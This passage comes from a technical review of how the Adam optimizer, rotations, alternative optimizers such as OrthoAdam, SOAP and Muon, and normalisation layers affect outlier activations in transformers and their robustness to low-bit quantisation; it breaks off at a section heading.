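Maes and colleagues tested this in 2024 without changing the network. At each step they rotated the gradient, let AdamW compute an update from it, and rotated the update back. Their main model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and they varied which weights the rotation mixed:

- A global rotation mixes all the weights of the network. It slowed training by 16 percent.
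- A layer-wise rotation mixes the weights within each matrix and did less damage.
- An input-wise rotation mixes the weights that leave the same neuron and did less damage still.
- An output-wise rotation mixes the weights that enter the same neuron. It did no harm, and GPT-2 even improved slightly.

The global rotation caused a much larger slowdown in a vision transformer, 96 percent, but hardly affected ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. Gradient descent trained GPT-2 equally well with and without the rotation, as expected.

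Broad rotations hurt Adam because they mix gradients of different sizes, so Adam can no longer scale each weight's update separately. Suppose one weight has gradients of size 1 and another has gradients of size 0.01, with unrelated signs. Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights move at a similar rate. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the two gradients, with an average square of about 0.5. Adam then divides both coordinates by the square root of that, about 0.71. When the update is rotated back, the second weight moves only a hundredth as far as the first, which is close to what gradient descent would do. If the two gradients had been similar in size, the rotation would have changed little. Consistent with this, Maes and colleagues found that the values of v were much more alike after training under a global rotation.

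With Adam, GPT-2 trained faster than in the original coordinates when Maes and colleagues rotated each matrix to the singular vectors of its gradient, which they recomputed every few hundred steps. They also estimated a stand-in for the smoothness constant of Xie, Mohamadi and Li. Like training speed, it got worse under global rotation and better under the singular-vector rotation. But it also got worse under output-wise rotation, which did not harm training.

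### Why rotating only the residual stream costs so little

Elhage and colleagues found that a model trains just as well when a fixed rotation acts only on its residual stream. This is consistent with the 16 percent slowdown, because rotating the stream mixes far fewer weights together.

In a reading matrix, rotating the residual stream mixes the weights that enter each hidden neuron, which makes it an output-wise rotation. In the embeddings, it mixes the numbers within each token's vector. Maes and colleagues found that mixing within a token's vector did no noticeable harm, but mixing the embeddings of different tokens did more damage than rotating any other type of layer. They suspected the cause was the large difference in frequency between common and rare tokens. Rotating the stream never mixes tokens, so Adam can still take suitably large steps for the rare ones.

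The match is incomplete. Rotating the stream mixes the weights that leave each hidden neuron in a writing matrix, and input-wise rotations of the whole network, which also mix these weights, slowed training somewhat. But those input-wise rotations also mixed the weights of different hidden neurons in the reading matrices, which rotating the stream does not do. The value matrices were another exception, since even rotating them output-wise hurt training slightly.

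Models that train equally fast can still differ, as Singh's attention heads showed, and sometimes they differ in quality. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied a two-layer network that separates one cluster of points in the plane from two others. The best boundary is bent, and Vasudeva and colleagues had shown that Adam learns a bent boundary on this task while gradient descent learns a straight one. When DePavia and colleagues rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. They proved a version of this result for sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages of past gradients.

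The sign rule allows such jumps. A gradient of (3, 0) gives the step (1, 0), but rotating the gradient by 6 degrees turns it into (2.98, 0.31), which gives the step (1, 1). The straight boundary in the proof is the line x₁ = −x₂, which is perpendicular to (1, 1).

### Why basis dependence alone does not predict outliers

None of these results requires a few coordinates to become huge. In simple cases, Adam's dependence on the basis has the opposite effect.

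Consider one token and a matrix U that writes to the residual stream. Let h be the hidden vector that U multiplies and δ the gradient with respect to the stream. The gradient for U is δhᵀ, so Adam's first step changes U by −η sign(δ) sign(h)ᵀ. On the same token, this changes what U writes by

−η sign(δ) (|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

Every stream coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. This change has a kurtosis of 1 instead of the Gaussian value of 3, so the basis is privileged, but there are no outliers.

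Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for complete training runs of linear classifiers. In their model, each class has a mean drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With enough dimensions and training, the weights that Adam learns for a class take the same signs as that mean, approach equal magnitude, and point about 37 degrees away from it. The result covers the weights of a single layer, not the activations of a deep network, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that any coordinate-wise optimizer must produce outliers.

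Something else must make a few coordinates grow faster than the rest, and steady gradients are one candidate. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by nearly η at every step, however small the gradient is, while a weight whose gradient fluctuates in sign makes moves that mostly cancel. But the equivariance test doesn't explain why steady gradients would be concentrated in a few residual coordinates.

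### How one training step changes the kurtosis

A 2024 calculation by He and colleagues comes closest to an explanation. It uses the kurtosis of channel magnitudes, which is the average of q² over coordinates divided by the square of the average q, where q is a coordinate's mean square over many tokens.

Suppose a training step changes a coordinate from x to x + Δ, with a different Δ for each token. Let a be the average of xΔ over the tokens and b the average of Δ². Then q becomes q + 2a + b, and q² grows by

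4aq + (4a² + 2bq) + 4ab + b².

Since Δ is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, these terms are of order η, η², η³ and η⁴. The linear term 4aq can be positive or negative. The quadratic term 4a² + 2bq is never negative, and 2bq is largest where q is already large. He et al. therefore expected the quadratic term to drive the growth.

In a 130-million-parameter model trained on code using Adam without momentum, the quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in the average of q², and the two higher-order terms were small. Three changes that reduce outliers also reduced the quadratic term: lowering the learning rate, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, and using SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system derived from past gradients. Raising ε brings Adam closer to gradient descent because a large ε outweighs √v̂ in the denominator.

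However, a positive quadratic term is not enough to raise the kurtosis, because the updates also raise the average q, whose square is the denominator. Take four coordinates with q = 1, 1, 1 and 9. The average of q² is 21 and the average q is 3, so the kurtosis is 21/3² ≈ 2.3. If an update adds 1 to each q, the average of q² rises to 28, but the kurtosis falls to 28/4² = 1.75. To raise the kurtosis, the updates must favour the coordinates that are already large, and the expansion does not explain why they would. He and colleagues saw this effect in their own transformer design without the usual normalisation layers. Its quadratic term was also large, but a falling linear term and a rising average q kept the kurtosis from growing as much.

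When He and colleagues restored momentum at the usual β₁ = 0.9, the linear term dominated instead. This may partly reflect how the change is divided into steps, since momentum spreads each gradient over many similar ones. If a value moves from 0 to 10 in a single step, its square grows by 100, all from the quadratic term. If it takes ten steps of 1, the quadratic terms add up to only 10, and the linear terms supply the other 90. The total change is the same, so the split between the terms can't by itself identify the cause.

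The quadratic term's total contribution also goes to zero as the learning rate η does, whereas basis dependence can remain. The term's contribution per step shrinks with η², while the number of steps needed to travel a given distance grows only as 1/η. When Singh used Adam to fill in missing entries in satellite and aerial image data, its solutions were hundreds to thousands of times further from those of gradient descent than two gradient-descent runs were from each other, even at the smallest learning rates. A low learning rate could therefore suppress outliers while leaving Adam as dependent on the coordinate system as before.

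## Training runs that change the optimizer

Adam depends on the coordinate system, but this alone doesn't show that it causes the outliers. To test whether it does, some researchers kept Adam and removed everything else that could favour the axes, while others replaced Adam and checked whether the outliers disappeared.

### Ruling out the other suspects

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues considered three possible causes of basis alignment in the residual stream: LayerNorm, floating-point rounding errors, and the Adam optimizer. They tested the first two on their 200-million-parameter model.

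The first test used a model trained with a norm that does not subtract the mean and has one learned scale for all coordinates. This norm treats every direction alike. The model performed as well as the one with LayerNorm, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed. Outliers can therefore arise without mean subtraction or a separate scale for each coordinate. The test does not rule out normalisation as a cause, since the new norm still rescales every vector.

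Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein proposed that rounding is the cause. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one can erase the small one. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 0.4 is stored as 1,000. A model could avoid this by giving its largest features their own coordinates. Rotating the finished model would then mix large features with small ones and raise the loss. As described earlier, the loss stayed at about 3.02 nats (units of the natural logarithm) after rotation. Rounding therefore does not matter when the finished model runs, but it could still matter during training, when gradients of very different sizes are also rounded.

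To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models, with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

- **Shared rotation.** Every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and reverses it when it writes. The stream's additions happen in one coordinate system, while the weights and Adam work in another.
- **Independent rotations.** Every read and every write has its own rotation. A single coordinate in one layer then corresponds to a mixture of all coordinates in the next.

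Both models had caught up with the ordinary one within about a billion tokens. The table shows where their activations were heavy-tailed.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis at the input to the feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

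With exact arithmetic, the layers would receive the same numbers under the shared rotation as in the ordinary model, and Adam would take the same steps. The rotation changes only how the stream's additions are rounded. The outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates and not in those where the additions happen, so they can't be there to protect the additions from rounding.

The independent rotations show that one layer alone has only a small effect. Large outliers form when many layers use the same coordinates, because the layers can then all add to the same one.

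This left Adam as the strongest remaining operation that depends on the coordinates. But Elhage and colleagues identified Adam by elimination and did not train a model with another optimizer. Any other process tied to the coordinates in which the weights are stored would explain the results equally well, so they attributed them to Adam only provisionally.

### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

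A 2024 test compared Adam with gradient descent plus momentum by training the same 12-million-parameter transformer with each optimizer on TinyStories, a collection of simple, machine-written children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small.

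Both models reached the same loss, so the difference in outliers doesn't come from one of them having learned less. The result is strong evidence that the choice of optimizer determines whether this model develops outliers, but it doesn't conclusively show why. Gradient descent has no preferred axes, but it also lacks Adam's separate step size for each weight, and its training run was far longer. Any of these differences could matter.

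Training length is probably not the main reason gradient descent produces smaller outliers. He et al. (2024) compared the two optimizers on an image-classification network that both trained at similar speeds, and the outliers were still smaller with gradient descent.

### OrthoAdam: Adam with different axes

A better control keeps Adam and changes only its axes. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, built such an optimizer and called it OrthoAdam. It draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each of the model's parameter arrays, such as a weight matrix, and keeps it fixed. With the array written as one long vector θ, each training step works as follows:

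1. Compute the gradient g as usual.
2. Rotate it: ḡ = Qg.
3. Update Adam's running averages m and v with ḡ and ḡ².
4. Compute Adam's step in the rotated coordinates: s̄ = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).
5. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and update the weights: θ ← θ − ηs.

Maes and colleagues used this operation to measure training speed. It does not rotate the model itself, which runs like any other once trained. Because each array has its own Q, the arrays also share no preferred directions.

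Kaul and colleagues tested OrthoAdam on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They trained each for 40,000 steps, or eight times as long with gradient descent. Many of the models used a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The modified version, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (1 + exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + …)

Softmax-1 adds one to the denominator of softmax, so the attention weights can sum to less than one and a head can give every token almost no weight. Kaul and colleagues introduced it to remove attention sinks, the tokens that receive much of the attention whatever their content.

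The table gives all their results. Only the first model has biases in its linear layers. "Single" means the RMSNorm has one learned scale, and "per channel" means it has one for each coordinate. Kurtosis is computed per token.

| Positions | Norm | Optimizer | Softmax-1 | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute (with biases) | LayerNorm | Adam | no | 26.9 | 291.7 | 1,675.9 |
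| absolute | LayerNorm | Adam | no | 26.9 | 263.7 | 1,104.0 |
| none | LayerNorm | Adam | no | 27.4 | 283.3 | 1,478.7 |
| rotary | LayerNorm | Adam | no | 25.6 | 391.9 | 2,577.4 |
| absolute | LayerNorm | Adam | yes | 26.5 | 244.7 | 648.6 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, per channel | Adam | yes | 26.6 | 230.4 | 628.6 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, single | Adam | yes | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, single | RMSProp | yes | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
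| absolute | RMSNorm, single | gradient descent, momentum | yes | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, single | gradient descent | yes | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, single | OrthoAdam | yes | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, single | OrthoAdam | no | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726.4 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, per channel | OrthoAdam | yes | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737.2 |
| absolute | LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | yes | 26.6 | 188.4 | 514.6 |

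Luo and colleagues suspected that positional embeddings cause outliers. Unlike their model without positional embeddings, the one in the third row learned almost as well as its counterpart with them, and its kurtosis was just as high.

Five of the models use softmax-1 and a single scale, and differ only in optimizer and training length. Adam gives a kurtosis of 140 and RMSProp gives 70. RMSProp has no momentum, so dividing each weight's gradient by its average size is enough to produce outliers. Gradient descent gives 3 to 5, and OrthoAdam gives 3.0 with almost the same perplexity as Adam.

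OrthoAdam's result is the best evidence that the direction of Adam's axes matters. It is an imperfect control because rotation also mixes gradients of different sizes, which makes Adam's step sizes more even. But the model trained with OrthoAdam learned about as well as with Adam, which agrees with a small test by Singh. In that test, a random rotation changed the matrix Adam found by about a third of its size, but didn't consistently bring it closer to the true matrix or move it further away.

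The effect also holds in larger models. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token and from 352 to 3.0 on other tokens. Perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary model.

### When OrthoAdam leaves outliers behind

OrthoAdam did far worse in the last three rows of the table. In two of them, the norm has a learned scale for every coordinate. With LayerNorm, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis only from 245 to 188, and with per-channel RMSNorm, the kurtosis was 381 with OrthoAdam and 230 with Adam.

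When each coordinate has its own learned scale, the model's axes remain special even if Adam's are rotated. Elhage and colleagues found outliers with Adam and a single scale, and Kaul and colleagues found them with a rotated Adam and separate scales. Either source of asymmetry therefore seems to be enough to produce outliers, so removing only one can fail to prevent them. Kaul and colleagues did not combine separate scales with gradient descent, so their table does not show whether the scales would produce outliers without an Adam-like optimizer.

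The remaining row combines OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax and has a kurtosis of 323. A second set of experiments, with longer training, helps explain this value by separating the first token from the rest. All these models have 130 million parameters and a single scale in each norm.

| Changes | GPT-2 style, first token | GPT-2 style, other tokens | Llama style, first token | Llama style, other tokens |
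|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2-style models, softmax-1 alone lowers the first token's kurtosis to roughly that of the other tokens, whose kurtosis hardly changes. OrthoAdam alone lowers the other tokens' kurtosis from 142 to 20, but the first token keeps most of its kurtosis. The kurtosis of 323 in the longer table therefore probably comes mostly from massive activations on the first token. These results support the distinction between the two kinds of outlier, since the optimizer mainly affects the outlier dimensions and the softmax mainly affects the massive activations.

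In the Llama-style models, by contrast, OrthoAdam alone seems to change nothing, although Kaul and colleagues write that each of their changes reduces outliers considerably. The rows for Adam and OrthoAdam without softmax-1 are suspiciously alike, with a perplexity of 17.4 in both and largest values on tokens after the first that average 1,627 and 1,629. Two different optimizers would rarely produce such similar models. Either OrthoAdam has no effect in this design without softmax-1, or its row reports a second run with ordinary Adam. The combined result of 6.9 shows that OrthoAdam does work in the Llama design once softmax-1 is in place.

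### Adam's settings, SOAP and Shampoo

Smaller changes to Adam also reduce outliers. In models with about 130 million parameters, He et al. lowered the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003, which made outliers smaller without slowing training.

Raising ε worked too, but at a cost in larger models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the kurtosis rose above 600 with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. With 10⁻⁵ it peaked below 10, but the model learned considerably more slowly. (These figures use the kurtosis of channel magnitudes.)

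He et al. also tested optimizers that compute their rotation from the gradients. SOAP keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient of a weight matrix, and runs Adam along their eigenvectors. If we rotate the model, the gradients and eigenvectors rotate with it. Adam therefore receives the same numbers as before, apart from possible changes of order and sign, which make no difference to Adam.

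He et al. compared AdamW with SOAP, and AdaFactor with a rotated version that works along the same eigenvectors as SOAP and closely resembles Shampoo. SOAP and the rotated AdaFactor each produced far smaller outliers than their unrotated counterparts. The normalization layers in these models had no learned scales.

Another experiment used a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, including its learned scales, and rounded the model's weights and activations to 8 bits after training. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above, except that SOAP uses the original ε.

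| Setting | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |

(Dropout sets random activations to zero during training.)

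SOAP had the fewest outliers, the best perplexity and by far the least damage from rounding. It also worked with separate learned scales, where OrthoAdam had failed. This could be because SOAP adapts its rotation to the gradients while OrthoAdam uses a random one, but the models and the kurtosis measures also differ.

Among the four AdamW models, outliers predict rounding damage poorly. The model with the highest kurtosis degraded the least. This could be chance, because the perplexities after rounding varied widely between attempts, but a larger study later found the same problem.

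### Fewer outliers but more damage from rounding

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers: AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD (which uses information about the curvature of the loss) and Scion (which has a similar motivation to Muon). Raising the learning rate increased the max-to-median ratio with every optimizer, as He and colleagues' results would suggest. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest.

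They then took a snapshot of each model at the same loss and rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits. Since models of the same size started with similar abilities, their accuracy after rounding shows how much damage it did. The table gives the average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, in percent. They used only three of the optimizers at 1.5 billion parameters.

| Optimizer | 50 million | 350 million | 760 million | 1.5 billion |
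|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 40.2 | 49.2 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Muon | 41.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| PSGD | 42.7 | 50.1 | 52.1 | – |
| Scion | 42.4 | 49.8 | 53.7 | – |
| Shampoo | 40.8 | 53.9 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| SOAP | 43.4 | 49.1 | 46.2 | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, Shampoo did best and Muon did worst, the opposite of what would be expected from their outliers. SOAP, the most successful optimizer in He and colleagues' experiments, was the best at 50 million parameters and the worst at 760 million. Across the six optimizers at that larger size, neither the max-to-median ratio nor kurtosis correlated with accuracy. Shampoo's lead is less certain than its accuracy suggests, because at 500 million parameters it had the best accuracy after rounding but also the highest loss.

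Vlassis and colleagues explain this by following the rounding error through the network. They measure the error after each step as the squared length of the change in the activations, relative to the squared length of the original activations. This error has three parts:

- the error inherited from earlier steps;
- the new error from rounding at this step;
- an interaction term, which depends on the angle between the first two.

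Outliers mainly affect the second part, because they make the rounding grid coarser. In almost every case, however, the inherited error was much larger than the other two parts. The gain, which is the factor by which a step multiplies the error it inherits, therefore matters most. Small differences in gain compound quickly, so over 50 steps a gain of 1.05 multiplies an error by about 11, while a gain of 1.10 multiplies it by about 117.

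Muon's linear layers had the highest gain, and those of AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Rounding barely changed the maximum amount by which the weight matrices could stretch a vector. The gains differed because the errors with AdamW and Shampoo pointed less towards the directions that the weights amplify. A model with small outliers can therefore still lose a lot of accuracy if its layers amplify the remaining errors.

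### Can both sets of results be right?

The first of two disagreements is about whether outliers predict rounding damage. He et al. found a strong correlation, but they rounded to 8 bits and mostly compared architectures and settings under AdamW. Vlassis et al. compared optimizers and rounded to 4 bits. If the optimizer changes how errors spread through the network, outliers can predict damage among models trained with the same optimizer but fail to do so across optimizers.

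The other disagreement is about Shampoo, which is rotation equivariant and should not favour any axis. It had small outliers in the experiments of He and colleagues and the largest of all in those of Vlassis and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **The architecture.** Vlassis and colleagues used the OLMo 2 design, whose learned scales favour the axes even if the optimizer for the matrices does not. He and colleagues used norms without scales for their comparison.
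- **The place of measurement.** Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers just before the head, where massive activations have usually disappeared. He and colleagues measured throughout the network, and their most extreme values were rarely in the last layers.
- **The optimizer itself.** He and colleagues ran AdaFactor along Shampoo's eigenvectors, not standard Shampoo.
- **The learning rate.** Vlassis and colleagues tuned it separately for each optimizer, and higher rates produce larger outliers.

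The first two factors seem the most important, because Kaul and colleagues showed that learned scales alone can undo the benefit of a rotated optimizer, and the two kinds of outlier are largest at different depths. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

### What the spread of Muon has changed

Muon is the first alternative to Adam to become common in large training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Kimi K2's developers trained the trillion-parameter model with a variant called MuonClip.

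These developers use Muon for only some of the parameters. In the usual arrangement, Muon trains the matrices inside the blocks, while AdamW trains the embeddings, the head, the biases and the norms' learned scales. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) follows the same arrangement.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis, which is 0 for Gaussian values, was

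- 1,819 with Adam;
- 1,575 with Muon for the blocks and Adam for the embeddings;
- 361 with Muon for the embeddings as well.

The usual arrangement thus removed only about 13 percent of the excess kurtosis, while extending Muon to the embeddings removed 80 percent. But Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embeddings because using Muon there slowed training by a further 6 percent. To reduce the excess kurtosis to 0.04, they also had to change the norms and add a learned matrix next to the embeddings. Their final model, trained on a trillion tokens, is probably the exception mentioned earlier, which has no extreme coordinates, so changing the optimizer only partly explains their absence.

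Their results also confirm that fewer outliers do not guarantee better performance after rounding. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the model trained with Muon throughout had a perplexity of about 1,000,000, compared with 934 for the model that kept Adam for the embeddings.

Vlassis and colleagues measured a low max-to-median ratio for Muon, which seems to conflict with the 1,575 that Park and colleagues found. The difference may again come from where each group measured, since a ratio taken just before the head would miss massive activations in the middle layers.

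There is no reliable evidence yet on whether switching to Muon after pre-training helps. In *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) first reported that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy when rounded to 4 bits than models fine-tuned with Adam. They later found that their software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW and warned readers not to rely on the result.

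The 1.4-billion-parameter comparison is still the best guide to the large Muon-trained models. It suggests that their outliers are somewhat smaller than they would have been with AdamW, but that most of the effect remains as long as AdamW trains the embeddings and each coordinate has its own learned scale.

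## The part played by normalisation layers and learned channel scales

OrthoAdam failed to prevent outliers whenever each coordinate had its own learned scale, so the optimizer can't be the only factor. A normalisation layer could encourage outliers through these scales, which act on single coordinates, or through the division before them, which lets the residual stream grow without changing the next layer's input.

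### How the scales and the division could each help a coordinate grow

Let δᵢ be the gradient with respect to output i of an RMSNorm layer. The gradient for the learned scale gᵢ is δᵢxᵢ / RMS(x), summed over tokens, and the gradient for the stream coordinate xᵢ includes the term gᵢδᵢ / RMS(x). The scale and the coordinate therefore each receive a larger gradient when the other is large. Rotating the stream would mix the coordinates and break up these pairs, so the learned scales make training depend on the stream's axes.

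The division by RMS(x) treats all directions alike, so it can't single out a coordinate, but it removes a limit on growth. Doubling every coordinate of x also doubles RMS(x), so the output stays the same. The gradient with respect to x halves, because a given change to x now affects the output half as much. Under gradient descent, the weights that write to the stream would move more slowly as the stream grew. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, so its steps stay about as large as before. This is a plausible reason for norms and Adam to reinforce each other, although the experiments below do not isolate it.

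When one coordinate grows alone, the norm limits how large it can be in the next layer's input. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, the outlier of 60 leaves RMSNorm at about 44 and a typical coordinate at 0.73. If the outlier grows to 600, it leaves the norm just under the maximum of 64, and a typical coordinate leaves at 0.11. The outlier that reaches the next layer grows by less than half, but that layer needs larger weights or scales to recover the other coordinates.

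### Outliers with every kind of norm

Kovaleva and colleagues found BERT's outliers by looking for extreme LayerNorm scales and offsets, which made those parameters an obvious possible cause. In 2024 He and colleagues tested this by training 130-million-parameter transformers on code with AdamW. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm with no learned scale. Outliers appeared with all three, and the model without scales had the highest kurtosis. Moving the norm from the input of each block to the stream itself, after each addition, did not prevent outliers either.

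They report that kurtosis peaked at more than 10,000 times its starting value. Their measure ranges only from 1 to 768 in these models, so the comparison makes sense only for the amount by which kurtosis exceeds 1.

Using a single scale for all channels reduced kurtosis somewhat in the models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, but kurtosis remained high. Both results indicate that Adam can produce outliers even without separate channel scales.

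All these norms keep the division, as does the one Elhage and colleagues tried. Measuring the division's effect requires removing the norms, but transformers without them usually train slowly or become unstable.

### The Outlier Protected block

He and colleagues designed a block that has no norm on the residual stream and still trains well:

x̂ = x + β Attention(x)

x_new = x̂ + β FeedForward(α x̂)

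It makes three changes to compensate for the missing norms.

1. The factor β, which is below 1 and roughly proportional to 1/√depth, shrinks what each block adds. A normal transformer gets a similar effect from its norms: the stream grows with depth while the input to each block keeps its size, so each addition is small relative to the stream.
2. The attention heads normalise their queries and keys. Otherwise the attention scores can grow until each token attends to only one other, which destabilises training. This norm acts inside the heads and not on the stream.
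3. An optional factor α keeps the inputs to the feed-forward nonlinearity close to size 1.

The new block matched the LayerNorm version at every size tested, with perplexities of 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters, 16.2 for both at 320 million and 13.9 for both at 1.2 billion. Leaving out the second change raised perplexity at 320 million from 16.2 to 16.6.

The Outlier Protected block produced far smaller outliers. At 1.2 billion parameters, the kurtosis of channel magnitudes peaked above 1,000 in the worst layer of the LayerNorm model and at about 20 in the Outlier Protected one. The gap stayed at a factor of ten or more throughout a longer run at that size, on 90 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters and 6 billion tokens, kurtosis exceeded 600 with the usual norms but stayed below 10 with the Outlier Protected block, at the same loss. These longer runs used plain feed-forward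 blocks because the gated kind found in most current models is a source of outliers.

The block changes several things at once, so the missing norms may not explain all of the reduction in outliers. When He and colleagues kept LayerNorm and only added a learned β that started at 0.1, peak kurtosis fell by about a factor of ten, though it stayed higher than in the Outlier Protected model, and perplexity rose by 0.2. They also put a single norm back into the Outlier Protected model, just before the head. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before the norm and hardly changed in the earlier ones. This is the clearest sign that a norm makes outliers grow in the part of the stream that feeds it.

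Overall growth of the stream does not explain the effect. The model that normalised the stream after each addition had smaller activations than the Outlier Protected model in every block but the first, yet its kurtosis was much higher. The effect also depends on the task. In a transformer image classifier, average kurtosis peaked at about 20 with LayerNorm and 4.5 with the Outlier Protected block, but by the end of training the LayerNorm model had the lower kurtosis.

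### Kurtosis and the similarity between tokens

He and colleagues looked for an explanation in how similar the vectors of different tokens are. Put n tokens into a table X with n rows and d columns, and rescale it so that the average squared entry is 1. If sⱼ² is the mean square of coordinate j, the kurtosis of channel magnitudes is then simply

K = (s₁⁴ + … + s_d⁴) / d.

Each entry of F = XᵀX is the dot product of two coordinates' values across the tokens, and the diagonal entries are Fⱼⱼ = n sⱼ². Each entry of T = XXᵀ is the dot product of two tokens' vectors.

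For a symmetric matrix, the sum of all squared entries equals the trace of the matrix times itself. Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change its trace, so

trace(XᵀX XᵀX) = trace(XXᵀ XXᵀ).

F and T therefore have the same sum of squared entries. The diagonal of F contributes n²(s₁⁴ + … + s_d⁴) = n²dK, which gives the identity:

n²d K + (squared off-diagonal entries of F) = (squared entries of T).

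If every token's vector has length √d, each entry of T is d times the cosine similarity of two tokens. The right side is nd² when the tokens' vectors are all orthogonal and n²d² when they are identical, so similar tokens allow a high kurtosis.

Dividing by n²d² and dropping the off-diagonal term gives a strict upper limit on K of d times the average squared similarity over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. In a model with 2,048 coordinates, a kurtosis of 1,000 therefore requires an average squared similarity of at least 0.49, or a typical similarity of about 0.7. Results from the 1.2-billion-parameter LayerNorm model are consistent with this limit. The layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8, and its kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together during training.

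Similar tokens do not necessarily produce outliers, however. Suppose two tokens are both (1.41, 0). The mean squares of the coordinates are 2 and 0, so K = 2, the highest value possible with two coordinates. Rotating both tokens by 45 degrees turns them into (1, 1), which gives K = 1, the lowest possible value. The tokens are as similar as before, but the similarity now appears in the off-diagonal entries of F, as a correlation between the two coordinates. For this reason, He and colleagues call their argument from similar tokens to outliers "not fully rigorous", though they prove a version of it for Gaussian features.

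The rotation symmetry would lead us to expect this gap. Rotating the stream never changes T, so similarity between tokens can't explain why large values line up with the axes. The optimizer seems to determine how the total is split between the diagonal and the rest of F. With SOAP and the rotated AdaFactor, tokens were even more similar than with the ordinary versions, but kurtosis was much lower because correlations between coordinates made up nearly all of the total.

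### Combining the block with SOAP

In the 8-bit experiment from the previous section, He and colleagues also compared LayerNorm and the Outlier Protected block with gated attention, a 2023 design by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort that keeps LayerNorm but lets an attention head switch off its output. Each cell gives the kurtosis, followed by the perplexity after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits. As before, each row keeps the earlier changes, except that SOAP uses the original ε.

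| Setting | LayerNorm | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 25.6; 63.4 | 4.5; 16.2 | 3.6; 16.01 |
| Without dropout | 46.7; 105.9 | 28.8; 18.7 | 7.1; 15.78 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4; 59.0 | 28.8; 17.04 | 12.0; 15.60 |
| Higher ε | 43.6; 216.2 | 16.0; 15.54 | 6.0; 15.62 |
| SOAP | 5.1; 16.43 | 16.7; 15.64 | 1.2; 14.87 |

With the best combination, rounding raised perplexity by only 0.16, from 14.71. Either the Outlier Protected block or SOAP alone was enough to avoid a collapse. The increase was at most 0.73 for the block with AdamW, and 1.63 for SOAP with LayerNorm. The default's 63.4 is an average over three rounding attempts with a standard deviation of 50, so it is only a rough estimate.

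Kurtosis predicts the damage less well across architectures than these extremes suggest. Gated attention, with a kurtosis of 28.8, ended at 17 to 19, while LayerNorm, with a lower kurtosis of 25.6, ended at 63.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

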